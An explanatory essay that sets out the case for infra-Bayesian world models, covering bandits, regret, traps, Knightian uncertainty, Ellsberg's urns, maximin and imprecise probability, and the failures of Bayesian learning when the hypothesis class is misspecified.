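# Non-realizability and Knightian uncertainty: the case for infra-Bayesian world models

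## Learning agents, priors and uncertainty without probabilities

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how an agent can learn and make decisions in a world too complicated for it to describe exactly. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed it as an alternative to Bayesian learning, in which an agent assigns probabilities to a set of hypotheses and updates those probabilities as evidence comes in. The main guarantees for Bayesian learners assume that one of the hypotheses is true. Kosoy and Appel argue that this assumption fails for any agent smaller than its world, and they build hypotheses from sets of probability distributions instead of single distributions. The theory grew out of Kosoy's research agenda in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably do what people want. A proof about how an AI system will behave is much less useful if it assumes that the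 system already has the right hypothesis. Sets of probabilities are a much older idea, and most of the early work on them came from economics and statistics.

### A machine with two levers

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting and observing the results. Its simplest standard example is the bandit. In the two-armed version used here, a machine has two levers, and each pull pays $1 or nothing. The player does not know the odds and wants to collect as much as possible.

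*An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (2025), a tutorial that uses the example of a bird stepping on levers for seeds, describes such a situation with two rules. The *environment* gives the probability of each next observation, given the history of past observations and actions. The *policy* determines what the agent does after each possible history. Together they determine the probability of every possible history. In an ordinary bandit, each lever's odds stay the same regardless of the history. The definition also covers machines whose odds depend on the history, such as one whose left lever gives a reward only if the agent has just pulled the right lever.

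Suppose the player knows that the right lever pays half the time. The left lever is either generous, paying with probability 0.8, or stingy, paying with probability 0.2. These two environments make up the player's *hypothesis class*, the set of environments that a learner can consider. A *prior* gives each hypothesis a starting weight, say one half. Averaging the hypotheses with their prior weights produces the *Bayesian mixture*, which is itself an environment. In the mixture, the first pull of the left lever pays with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. If that pull pays, Bayes' rule raises the weight on "generous" to 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. This new weight is the *posterior*, and the chance that a second pull pays rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If the first pull fails, the weight on "generous" drops to 0.2 and the chance that the second pull pays drops to 0.32.

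Learning theorists score a policy by its *regret*, the gap between what an agent earned and what a stated benchmark policy would have earned. The usual benchmark is the best policy for someone who knew the environment from the start. Suppose a player tries the left lever once, stays with it if it pays, and otherwise pulls right from then on. Over ten pulls of a generous machine, this player expects $7.46, against $8 for someone who knew the machine was generous, so the expected regret is $0.54. On a stingy machine the player expects $4.16 against $5, a regret of $0.84. Better policies keep testing both levers. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) restates a standard result for an algorithm that always pulls the lever with the highest optimistic estimate. With two levers and payoffs scaled to lie between −1 and 1, its expected regret over N pulls stays below 8√(2N ln N) + 6. Over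 a million pulls that is at most about 0.04 per pull, and the bound per pull keeps shrinking as N grows. The result holds for any odds on the levers, provided they never change.

A guarantee that regret per pull will fade to nothing must also rule out *traps*, which are actions whose bad consequences cannot be undone. Suppose that pulling one of the levers, even once, jams the machine for good, while the other lever pays $1 every time, and the player doesn't know which is which. A player who starts with the left lever with probability p expects to lose a fraction p of all possible winnings if left is the trap, and a fraction 1 − p if right is. One of these fractions is at least a half, however long the game lasts. The tutorial takes its version of this example, in which the two outcomes are heaven and hell, from the AI theorist Marcus Hutter.

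The other condition concerns the hypothesis class. A learning problem is *realizable* when the class contains the true environment with positive prior weight, however small. Such a prior has a *grain of truth*. Classical theorems then guarantee that the agent's predictions converge on the truth, at least for the observations that its own policy produces. When the true environment is not in the class, the problem is *non-realizable* and the prior is *misspecified*. The player above faces such a problem if the left lever pays only straight after a pull of the right one. Alternating between the levers would earn $0.75 a pull on average. A player who tries the left lever once and sees it fail settles on the right lever and gives up $0.25 a pull forever, because neither "generous" nor "stingy" allows a payout that depends on the previous pull.

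### Why an agent cannot model its world exactly

Adding the missing hypothesis works for a toy machine, but *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025), from the same series as the tutorial, gives two reasons why it won't work in general. First, by the "no free lunch" theorems, no learner can allow for every possible environment, so it must leave some out. Second, an agent cannot specify a hypothesis of greater computational complexity than itself, a limit the post calls *irreflexivity*.

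An AI system runs on hardware that is part of the world, so an exact model of the world would have to include an exact model of the system itself, along with everything else. Other agents make this harder. Suppose that Omega, the stock name in decision theory for a very good predictor, has a perfect model of a man called Bob. If Bob also had a perfect model of Omega, that model would contain a perfect model of Bob.

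A second argument doesn't depend on comparing sizes. Suppose the player at the two-lever machine could consult, before each pull, a prediction of which lever it was about to choose. An engineer could build a player that reads the prediction and pulls the other lever. The prediction would always be wrong for that player, so no method of self-prediction can be both available to the players it predicts and right about players of every design. A program can store a full copy of its own source code, but the difficulty is getting the result of running that code before it has run. The argument rules out only a general method. A player that always pulls left can easily predict itself, and many agents might still be right about much of their own behaviour.

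One reader of the 2025 post doubted that this hurts a learner much, and gave an example using graphs, which are sets of dots with some pairs joined by lines. Suppose the unknown truth is either the size of the largest group of dots that are all joined to one another, or the size of the largest group with no joins at all. Both functions are infeasible to compute on large graphs, so an efficient learner can simulate neither. But it can find out which one is true with a single question, by asking for the value on a graph of n dots with every pair joined. The answer is n for the first function and 1 for the second. Kosoy replied that such cases are contrived, and finds it extremely implausible that a hypothesis class people could actually write down, and a learner could feasibly learn, would contain an exact description of the real universe.

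That seems right, and the learner in the example also learns the name of the true function but still can't work out its value on the next large graph. But the reply is a judgement of plausibility that nobody has proved, and a good part of the case for infra-Bayesianism depends on it.

### From Knight's risks to Ellsberg's urns

An agent without a true hypothesis may still know, for instance, that the left lever pays at least four times in ten, whatever drives it. But it has no single probability to work with. Doubts about whether every uncertainty has a numerical probability are old, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* quotes the logician George Boole expressing one in 1854.

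In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) made the distinction between risk and uncertainty central to a theory of profit. He sorted probability judgements by where their numbers come from. With a fair die, one can calculate the chances. Nobody can calculate how many champagne bottles will burst in a cellar, but records show a steady proportion, so the producer can treat the loss as a fixed cost. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can use neither method, because the decision is too unlike any other to belong to a group with known frequencies. Knight called the measurable cases "risk" and cases like the factory "uncertainty". *Knightian uncertainty* now means uncertainty to which the agent attaches no single probability.

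Knight thought that people facing a single isolated decision, such as a bet, would act the same under uncertainty as under risk. He wrote that a man who knows only that an urn contains red and black balls "would have to act on the supposition that the chances are equal". This left room for others to argue that the distinction was unnecessary. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Leonard Savage in the 1950s proposed inferring a person's probabilities from the bets they prefer. Savage proved that anyone whose choices obey certain axioms acts as though every event had a definite probability, and on this view there is no uncertainty distinct from risk.

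Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity and the Savage Axioms*, tested the idea with two urns, each containing 100 balls that are either red or black. One has 50 of each colour, and the other has an unknown mixture. A bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from a given urn is a given colour. Most people Ellsberg asked didn't care which colour they bet on within either urn, but for both colours they preferred to bet on the urn with the known mixture.

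No single prior produces this pattern. Let q be the probability of red in the unknown urn. For someone who values money linearly, the bet on red is worth 100q dollars and the bet on black 100(1 − q) dollars. These add up to $100, so they cannot both be less than $50.

Now suppose the person holds a set of probabilities, in which the chance q of red in the unknown urn ranges from 0.4 to 0.6. Buying the bet on red for p dollars has an expected gain of 100q − p. In the worst case, q = 0.4 and the gain is 40 − p. Declining the bet brings 0, so the bet is worth buying for up to $40. For black, the worst case is q = 0.6, and the bet is again worth 100 × (1 − 0.6) = $40.

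| Bet paying $100 | Worth with a single prior q | Worth with red between 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Known urn, red | $50 | $50 |
| Known urn, black | $50 | $50 |
| Unknown urn, red | 100q | $40 |
| Unknown urn, black | 100(1 − q) | $40 |

The range from 0.4 to 0.6 is a simple example of a *credal set*, a closed convex set of probability distributions used in place of a single distribution. (A convex set contains every weighted average of its members, and a closed set contains its own boundary.) The *lower expectation* of a bet is its smallest expected value across the distributions in the set, here $40. *Maximin* is the rule of choosing the option with the highest lower expectation.

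Kosoy, who works through the same urns, also explains why we may as well require the set of distributions to be convex. Suppose the person is sure that the unknown urn has either 40 red balls or 60, so the set of probabilities of drawing red is {0.4, 0.6}. Taking the *convex hull* adds every probability in between. A bet's expected value under a weighted average of two distributions is the same weighted average of its two expected values, so it is never lower than the smaller of the two. The added distributions therefore leave every option's lower expectation unchanged, and maximin picks the same option as before.

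Ellsberg's evidence was informal. The paper reports no counts, and the bets were hypothetical, though Ellsberg cited a nearly identical experiment by the economist John Chipman with similar results. More tellingly, many people, including Savage when Ellsberg last asked, stuck to their choices after seeing the conflict with the axioms. This shows that reasonable people treat the two urns differently on reflection, but Ellsberg declined to settle whether they should.

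### Maximin from axioms

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler supplied the missing foundation. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1989, proved that a person's preferences satisfy a short list of axioms exactly when there are a utility function u and a non-empty closed convex set C of probability distributions such that the person ranks every act f by

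min over P in C of the expected value of u(f) under P.

As long as the person prefers at least one option to another, their preferences determine C uniquely. Most of the axioms are familiar from theories like Savage's: the person can rank any two options, the ranking is consistent and has no sudden jumps, and an option that is at least as good in every state of the world is at least as good overall. The important change is to the independence axiom. The classical axiom requires that if you prefer f to g, you also prefer a coin toss between f and any third option h to a coin toss between g and h. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when h is a constant, meaning its value doesn't depend on the state of the world. They call the weaker axiom *certainty-independence*.

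The urns illustrate the restriction. Suppose the bet on red from the unknown urn is worth $40 to a person, who therefore prefers $45 in cash. Now mix each option, by the toss of a fair coin, with the bet on black from the same urn. If a fraction q of the balls is red, the mixture of the red and black bets wins with probability ½q + ½(1 − q) = ½ whatever q is, so it is worth $50. The mixture of the cash and the black bet is worth $22.50 plus, at worst, $20, or $42.50. The preference reverses because the black bet hedges the red bet but not the cash. If each option is mixed with a sure $10 instead, the red mixture is worth $25 and the cash mixture $27.50, so the person still prefers the cash.

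A further axiom, *uncertainty aversion*, favours hedging. If the person is indifferent between two options, any mixture of them is at least as good as either. Together the two axioms describe how an unknown probability should affect a choice, and someone who rejects maximin has to say which one is wrong. By the maximin standard, a player who may bet on either colour from the unknown urn does better to toss a coin for the colour ($50) than to name one ($40). A Bayesian never gains from randomising like this. The maximin player's advantage assumes that the contents of the urn can't depend on how the coin lands.

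Ellsberg had already objected that pure maximin ignores any evidence a person has about which distributions are likelier. His own rule takes a weighted average of the expected value under the person's best estimate and the worst-case expected value, with the person's confidence in the estimate as the weight on the first. For example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones in unknown proportion, and the prize for a correct bet is worth 6 units of utility. If the person's best estimate is 30 black balls and their confidence in it is ¼, a bet on red is worth 2 and a bet on black is worth ¼ × 2 + ¾ × 0 = 0.5.

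The compromise gives the same value as Gilboa and Schmeidler's maximin rule on a smaller credal set, made by moving every distribution a quarter of the way towards the best estimate. The lowest chance of black is then 1/12 instead of 0, so the worst-case value is 6 × 1/12 = 0.5. The objection is therefore about which set to use, and an agent with good evidence should use a small one. It is still a fair objection to careless uses of maximin, in which the set includes everything that isn't strictly impossible.

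### Buying prices and selling prices

The statistician Peter Walley turned the idea into a full theory of inference in a 1991 book. *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems* (Walley, 1996) summarises the theory in terms of prices. The lower expectation of a gamble is the highest price you would pay for it, and the upper expectation is the lowest price you would sell it for. For the red bet on the unknown urn, these are $40 and $60. Bayesians require the two prices to be equal, which Walley calls the "dogma of precision".

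A system of buying prices is coherent if it meets three conditions. The price of a gamble is at least the smallest amount the gamble can pay. Multiplying a gamble by a positive number multiplies its price by the same number. The price of two gambles together is at least the sum of their separate prices. In the urn example it is more than the sum, because the bets on red and black are worth $40 each but together pay $100 for certain.

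Walley and the maximin theorists disagree about what to do between the buying and selling prices. If the red bet trades at $45, the maximin choice is to do nothing, since the worst case is −$5 for buying, −$15 for selling, and 0 for doing nothing. Walley's model doesn't determine a choice at that price, and buying or selling may each be reasonable. Gilboa and Schmeidler assume that a person can rank any two options, which Walley's theory does not require. Infra-Bayesian agents, like Gilboa and Schmeidler's, always have a ranking.

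Walley also warned against reading a credal set as bounds on an unknown true probability. In most problems, he argued, that number has no useful meaning. *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability* (Walley, 1999) gives an example in which the unknown part is a mechanism. Someone tosses a fair coin, and then either tosses it again or sets it down by hand, perhaps to match the first result or to oppose it. Each result taken alone is heads with probability ½. The agent doesn't know how the two results are related, so the credal set contains every joint distribution that gives each result even odds. The probability of two heads can be anything from 0 to ½, but the expected number of heads is exactly 1 under every distribution in the set. The agent can therefore be precise about what it knows without assuming how the results are related. Working with lower expectations instead of the set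 loses no information, because each closed convex set corresponds to exactly one coherent system of lower expectations.

The same approach works for the two-lever machine when something as complicated as the player controls the left lever. The player may have no hypothesis that predicts the lever pull by pull, but can still be right that each pull, given everything that has happened so far, pays with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. If the right lever pays with probability 0.45, maximin means pulling it every time, for an expected $0.45 a pull. This caution costs the player up to $0.15 a pull in expectation, if the left lever pays with probability 0.6 throughout. With only this credal set, the player can never find that out, because no run of payouts changes the range for the next pull. To learn, the player needs several candidate sets and a way of choosing among them. Since the player's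 behaviour affects what it sees, each candidate has to supply a credal set for every policy. Kosoy and Appel call such a hypothesis a law.

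## What Bayesian learning guarantees, and what fails when the truth is left out

A single Bayesian mixture is simpler for an agent to hold than several candidate credal sets, and it performs very well when it includes the truth. Whether the added complexity of credal sets is worthwhile depends on how badly a single mixture performs when the truth is missing from it.

### Learning with a grain of truth

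Suppose the two-lever machine is generous, and a player who starts with even odds on "generous" and "stingy" keeps pulling the left lever. Every payout multiplies the odds on "generous" by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and every failure divides them by 4. After eight payouts in ten pulls, the odds are 4⁶ = 4,096 to 1, and the player's forecast for the next pull is 0.7999, compared with a true chance of 0.8.

The statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general result of this kind in 1962. Their theorem relates the true distribution μ over endless sequences of observations to the learner's Bayesian mixture ξ. It assumes that μ is *absolutely continuous* with respect to ξ, meaning that any event with probability zero under ξ also has probability zero under μ. A grain of truth is enough for this, because if μ has prior weight w > 0, then ξ(A) ≥ w·μ(A) for every event A. Under this assumption,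 the learner's forecast of the whole future converges to the true one with probability 1 under μ. The convergence is in *total variation distance*, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

The proof in QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture from an open-source economics teaching project, tracks the ratio of the observed history's probability under μ to its probability under ξ. The learner's expected value for this ratio after the next observation equals its present value. With a grain of truth, the ratio also never exceeds 1/w. A quantity with both properties must converge. Once the ratio has converged, the learner expects no future observation to distinguish μ from ξ, so the two must give nearly the same forecasts. For the player above, w is ½, and the ratio rises from 1 towards its upper bound of 2 as the weight on "generous" approaches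 1.

Absolute continuity is sufficient for good forecasts but not necessary, so leaving out the truth does not always ruin them. QuantEcon simulates two people watching a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. One starts out expecting heads on 11% of flips and the other on 89%. Both spread their priors smoothly over every possible bias, so they give probability 0 to the event that the long-run frequency of heads is exactly 0.65. That event has true probability 1, so the Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not apply. Yet after 600 flips their forecasts for the next flip are about 0.635 and 0.647. *Compatible Measures and Merging* gives many more cases in which forecasts of the near future converge on the truth without absolute continuity.

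The theorem also covers only what the learner observes under the policy it follows, a limit that matters more for agents that act. The player in the earlier example gives up on the left lever after one failure, which happens one time in five on a generous machine. From then on this player correctly forecasts that the right lever pays half the time, so the theorem holds. But the player never pulls the left lever again, so the weight on "generous", the true hypothesis, stays at 0.2 forever after starting at ½, and each pull earns $0.30 less on average than it could.

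### Players who learn about each other

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, applied the theorem to people who play the same game repeatedly, each starting with beliefs about the others' strategies. If those beliefs are compatible with the strategies actually used, Bayesian updating eventually gives each player accurate forecasts of the play. Players who know their own payoffs and respond optimally to these forecasts end up close to a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player could gain by changing only their own.

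The compatibility condition is again absolute continuity, which is much harder to justify in a game. Suppose two people play matching pennies, in which one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. Each assumes that the other shows heads with some fixed unknown probability, and each plays the best response to the frequencies so far. Both players are then reacting to the history of play, but neither has a hypothesis in which the other does so. Widening the hypotheses to include reacting opponents changes how each player behaves, and the new behaviour may fall outside the other's wider class. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, questioned how much the condition leaves to be learned, since it already requires the players to agree about which events are possible. Later theorists found very simple games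 in which rational players who are unsure of one another's payoffs almost never learn to predict each other, even approximately.

### When every hypothesis is wrong

When the hypothesis class omits the truth, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* determines where the posterior concentrates. For a true distribution P and a hypothesis Q, it is the average of log(P(x)/Q(x)) over outcomes x drawn from P. It is zero only when P and Q agree, and it measures how fast evidence accumulates against Q.

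Suppose the left lever really pays with probability 0.6, and the player still considers only 0.8 ("generous") and 0.2 ("stingy"). With natural logarithms, the divergence to "generous" is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.2) ≈ 0.105, and the divergence to "stingy" is about 0.382. The log odds on "generous" therefore grow by an average of 0.382 − 0.105 = 0.277 per pull. The player ends up certain of "generous", the nearer of the two hypotheses, but its forecast stays wrong by 0.2.

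Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved the general version for independent observations. Under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to the hypotheses with the smallest divergence. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended this result to models with infinitely many parameters and worked out how fast the posterior converges.

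Several hypotheses may tie for nearest to the truth, and Berk found that the posterior then need not converge. In the two-lever machine, for example, if the left lever pays exactly half the time, "generous" and "stingy" are equally far from the truth. The odds of "generous" against "stingy" are 4 raised to the power of payouts minus failures, and that difference follows a random walk. After 100 pulls, there is a better than one-in-three chance that the odds are at least a million to one in favor of one hypothesis or the other. But the difference keeps returning to zero, so the player never stops switching between being nearly certain of one false hypothesis and nearly certain of the other.

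Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, use the same pair of hypotheses to show that a learner whose hypotheses are all wrong may need far more data to find the best of them than if one were true. The probability that 50 observations fail to favour 0.8 over 0.2 is about one in ten when the true chance is 0.6, but below one in ten thousand when it is 0.8.

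Finding the best available model also doesn't tell the learner how far to trust it. Suppose a statistician estimates an average from measurements whose variance is 4, using a model that fixes the variance at 1. The posterior centres on the right average but is only half as wide as it should be. Its 95% intervals contain the true average only about 67% of the time, whether there are a hundred measurements or a million. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews this failure and the many proposed repairs. More data reduces the influence of a poor prior but generally does not correct a misspecified model.

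### A regression that prefers the wrong models

Grünwald and van Ommen built an ordinary-looking regression problem in which a Bayesian learner does much worse than its best hypothesis for a long time, despite what Berk's result might suggest.

A learner predicts a number Y from up to 50 input variables. The true value of Y is 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus random noise. The learner averages over linear models that use the first p inputs, for every p from 0 to 50. The only mistake in these models is that they treat the noise as the same size everywhere. Each data point is equally likely to be one of two types. In the first, the inputs are random and the noise has a variance of 1/20. In the second, called "easy", the inputs and Y are all exactly zero. The easy points fit the correct formula exactly, and the class contains that formula. The hypothesis nearest to the truth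 in Kullback–Leibler divergence uses only the first four inputs, with the right coefficients.

Averaged over 30 runs, standard Bayesian learning put most of its weight on models with far too many inputs. Until it had seen about 100 data points, its squared prediction error was roughly three times the best achievable, and it was overconfident about its accuracy. It did very well in a control experiment without the easy points, where the model was correct. Raising the number of available inputs from 50 to 100 did no harm in the control, but it delayed the learner's recovery in the misspecified problem.

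This happens because Bayes' rule scores hypotheses by the *log score*, which depends on the probability that a forecast gave to what happened. A good log score here requires a forecast that is narrow at the easy points and wide everywhere else. No single model in the class provides one, but a mixture of complicated models can. Their predictions are nearly the same when all the inputs are zero and spread apart as the inputs move away from zero, so their average has about the right shape. The posterior therefore favours a mixture of complicated models, each of which predicts Y badly. A general bound limits how much log score a mixture can lose to its best member, even when every member is wrong. The experiment doesn't contradict this bound, because the learner did badly on squared error, which the bound does not cover.

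Grünwald and van Ommen propose to repair this by raising each likelihood to a power below 1, so that evidence moves the posterior more slowly. In a polynomial version of the problem, their method chose a power of about 0.4 and performed well. Choosing the power with Bayesian methods failed, so the correction has to come from outside Bayes' rule.

The word "inconsistency" in the title of Grünwald and van Ommen's paper is stronger than their experiments strictly support. With 50 or 100 inputs the learner eventually recovered, and the permanent failure with infinitely many inputs is an extrapolation from how recovery slows as inputs are added. Grünwald and John Langford had earlier proved a permanent failure in a more artificial classification problem. Grünwald and van Ommen call their own misspecified data "evilly chosen" and say that whether the effect occurs in real data needs further study.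 The effect did persist, on a smaller scale, when the easy points were close to zero rather than exactly zero. Although the data are artificial, statisticians often make the same modelling mistake of assuming constant noise.

### Observations that depend on the past

These results assume independent observations, which an agent in the world rarely gets. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, proved a version of Berk's result for observations that depend on the past in complicated ways. In this version, the divergence becomes a rate, h, which is how much divergence each further observation adds in the long run. The posterior weight on a hypothesis then shrinks exponentially, at a speed equal to its rate minus the lowest rate in the class. The error in the learner's forecast of the next observation, measured by the square of a standard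 distance between distributions, eventually stays below that lowest rate.

A learner's forecasts can converge on the truth even when all its hypotheses are false. Shalizi gives the example of a source that produces 0s and 1s in which the 1s always come in runs of even length. The hypotheses are all the rules that predict the next symbol from a fixed number of previous ones, however large. Every rule is wrong, because after a long enough run of 1s the symbols it uses no longer show whether the run's length so far is odd or even. But this happens less often for rules that use more symbols, and their divergence rates get as close to zero as you like. So with a suitable prior the learner's forecasts converge on the truth.

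The guarantee requires that, for each hypothesis, the logarithm of the probability it gives to the data, divided by the number of observations, settle to a fixed value. Sources whose statistics are stable over time, such as the one with even runs, typically meet this condition. The prior must also not give too much weight to hypotheses whose poor fit takes a long time to show. An example is the family of hypotheses under which some finite sequence repeats forever. Some member of the family always fits the past data perfectly, and if the prior gives the family too much weight, the learner keeps moving from one member to the next as the data refute each one. Whether a prior meets this condition also depends on the true source, and Shalizi found no way to guarantee convergence by conditions on the prior alone.

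*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives the example of a learner that assumes a coin has some fixed bias and at first considers all biases equally likely. By *Laplace's rule of succession*, after n flips with k heads, the learner's probability of heads on the next flip is (k + 1)/(n + 2). If the flips alternate between heads and tails, this forecast converges to ½. The learner misses the pattern, but ½ is the best approximation that a fixed bias allows.

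Now let the flips come in blocks that double in length: 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails, and so on.

| Block just finished | Flips so far | Heads so far | Forecast of heads | Next block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head | 1 | 1 | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 | 2 tails |
| 2 tails | 3 | 1 | 2/5 = 0.40 | 4 heads |
| 4 heads | 7 | 5 | 6/9 ≈ 0.67 | 8 tails |
| 8 tails | 15 | 5 | 6/17 ≈ 0.35 | 16 heads |
| 16 heads | 31 | 21 | 22/33 ≈ 0.67 | 32 tails |
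| 32 tails | 63 | 21 | 22/65 ≈ 0.34 | 64 heads |

The forecast swings between 2/3 and roughly 1/3 forever, and it is least accurate at the start of each new block. Each block is about as long as all the earlier ones together, so the learner needs a third of the block to get back to ½. Over the first 1,023 flips, someone who always guesses the side that Laplace's rule favours is wrong 341 times, while guessing that the next flip will match the last is wrong nine times. Shalizi's theorem does not apply because the frequency of heads never converges, so the average log-probability of the data does not converge under any bias other than ½.

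### From forecasts to actions

Someone who uses Laplace's rule to bet on the alternating coin can lose money forever. When the sequence starts with heads, the rule gives heads a probability of exactly ½ after an even number of flips. After an odd number n, it gives heads a probability of ½ + 1/(2(n + 2)), but the next flip is always tails. Suppose the person may bet $1 at even odds on each flip, and bets whenever the forecast favours a side. This policy is optimal under their prior, yet it loses $1 on every second flip. The loss depends on the odds being exactly even. If a winning bet pays 99 cents instead of a dollar, the forecast soon gets too close to ½ to justify betting, and the person stops after 98 losses.

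A forecast can be very close to the best in its class while the actions based on it fail every time. David Matolcsi published two constructions in 2023 that demonstrate the general point for agents.

A policy can have low regret in every environment in the hypothesis class and still do as badly as possible in an environment outside it. Suppose that in each round the agent chooses between action X, which costs nothing, and action Y, which costs $1, and then sees a 0 or a 1. The hypothesis class contains only bandits, so under every hypothesis the chance of seeing a 1 depends only on the current action. The policy plays Y as long as the observations run 0, 1, 0, 1, and so on, and plays X forever after the first break in the pattern. If both symbols are equally likely, the pattern continues each round with probability ½, so the expected total cost is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = $2. For any other odds, it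 is still below $2.20. The regret per round therefore goes to zero in every environment in the class. But if the observations do alternate, the policy loses $1 in every round, which is the maximum possible loss.

Adding the alternating sequence to the class fixes this policy but not the general problem. Matolcsi's next class consists of all machines with finitely many hidden states in which the agent can always get from any state to any other. A policy can then have the same fault on the sequence with a 1 at every position not divisible by a square larger than 1, and a 0 elsewhere. When losses depend only on the agent's own actions, as they do here, a counting argument shows that the same fault can arise with any class whose hypotheses can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each hypothesis can give positive probability to at most countably many complete sequences, since those probabilities add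 up to no more than 1. All the hypotheses together therefore cover only countably many sequences, but there are uncountably many. Some sequence must then have a vanishing probability under every hypothesis, and a policy can misbehave on that sequence with almost no increase in its expected loss under the hypotheses in the class.

This construction is very contrived, as Matolcsi admits. Somebody has to plant the fault, and it is hard to see why any reasonable training process would produce it. But it shows that doing well across a broad class doesn't guarantee that an agent will do well outside it. An optimal Bayesian agent can't have this fault under mild conditions. Suppose the agent knows that its actions don't affect what it sees, and at least one of its hypotheses assigns every finite sequence a positive probability. Then replacing Y with X in any situation lowers its expected cost, so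 the optimal policy never plays Y.

In Matolcsi's other construction, the agent lacks that knowledge. Seeing a 1 now costs $10, and seeing a 0 costs nothing, while Y still costs $1 more than X. In truth the agent's actions have no effect on what it sees, so it should always play X. But it also considers hypotheses in which playing Y brings more 0s later, so it experiments for a while and finds no effect. Then the observations spell out a message in Morse code, saying that nothing the agent did has mattered so far, but if it plays Y until turn 1,000, it will see 0s for the next 1,000 turns. The agent does so, but the promised 0s don't come. A new message contains an apology and the same offer for turn 10,000, and so on.

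Whether the agent keeps complying depends on its prior. If the prior gives fairly high weight to hypotheses in which such messages appear and are true, and very little to any others in which they appear, then after seeing a message repeated a few times, the agent assigns a probability of at least ½ to its being true. Each broken promise refutes one hypothesis, but the next message supports another that has not yet been refuted.

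The deception ends only because the agent values distant rewards less. Suppose a reward n turns away counts γ^n times as much as one now, with γ just below 1, so that the agent's effective lifetime is about 1/(1 − γ) turns. At turn t, the agent believes that playing Y loses 1 unit of reward now and has an even chance of preventing a loss of 10 at about turn 10t. Playing Y therefore seems worthwhile as long as 5γ^(9t) is greater than 1, or until t is about 0.18 lifetimes. The agent spends roughly the first 18% of its lifetime on a useless action, however long that lifetime is. None of its hypotheses contains a trap, since under each of them the consequences last for a limited time, and the optimal policy learns every environment in the class, but the environment with the false messages is outside the class.

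In this construction the policy is optimal for its prior, but the prior is contrived, because it has to favour truthful messages heavily over false ones and over messages that mean the reverse. A hypothesis under which the agent is rewarded for disobeying is about as simple as one under which it is rewarded for obeying, so a prior based on simplicity might well protect the agent. Matolcsi was unsure whether it would, and noted that similar messages could mislead an infra-Bayesian agent with an equally odd prior.

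"No guarantees" thus has a narrow, exact meaning. A policy whose regret per round vanishes in every environment in the hypothesis class may still have the maximum possible regret in an environment outside it. Even if the policy is optimal for a prior with positive weight on every environment in the class, its regret outside the class may never vanish, however long the agent lives. The agent may still do well in a particular outside environment, and a Bayesian learner does predict Shalizi's source with even runs well. But proving that it will do well requires a further assumption about the environment, which the agent cannot establish by inspecting its prior.

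## Whether a large enough mixture solves the problem

A Bayesian would naturally respond to these failures by adding more hypotheses. Updating by Bayes' rule cannot reveal a pattern that no hypothesis describes, but adding a hypothesis to a mixture does little harm to its predictions, and this is guaranteed even if none of the hypotheses is true.

### What an extra hypothesis costs

The guarantee concerns *log loss*. A forecast that gave probability p to what actually happened has a log loss of ln(1/p), measured in nats. The loss is 0.69 nats when p is ½ and 0.01 nats when p is 0.99. Probabilities of successive observations multiply, so a forecaster's total log loss over a sequence x is ln(1/P(x)), where P(x) is the probability it gave to the whole sequence.

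Let ξ be a Bayesian mixture and ν any hypothesis in it, with prior weight w. The mixture's probability for x is a sum of terms, one of which is w·ν(x), and none of them is negative. Therefore

ξ(x) ≥ w·ν(x), and, taking logarithms,

ln(1/ξ(x)) ≤ ln(1/ν(x)) + ln(1/w).

The mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any hypothesis in it by at most ln(1/w), where w is the hypothesis's weight. This holds wherever the sequence x came from. If a hypothesis has a weight of 1/1000, the mixture can fall behind it by at most ln 1000 ≈ 6.9 nats, about the loss from ten coin-flip forecasts, however long the sequence is. Ryabko (2019), in *On Asymptotic and Finite-Time Optimality of Bayesian Predictors*, notes that this works for any list of hypotheses, even an infinite one. For example, if the kth hypothesis has a weight of 1/(k(k + 1)), the mixture can fall behind the thousandth by at most about 13.8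 nats.

This bound guarantees a large improvement for the coin that lands in blocks of doubling length. Over the first 1,023 flips, Laplace's rule has a total log loss of about 654 nats, not much better than the 709 from always forecasting ½. Suppose a mixture gives weight 1/1000 to the hypothesis that each flip matches the last with probability 0.99, and the rest to Laplace's rule. That hypothesis loses about 52 nats in total, so the mixture loses at most 59.

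### Solomonoff's universal prior

Ray Solomonoff, whose work around 1960 started the field of algorithmic information theory, extended the mixture to include every hypothesis that a computer can run. His weighting, the *universal prior*, gives a hypothesis whose shortest program is k bits long a weight of roughly 2^−k. By the log-loss bound, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any such hypothesis by at most k ln 2 nats, or 0.69 nats per bit of program, plus a constant that depends on the programming language.

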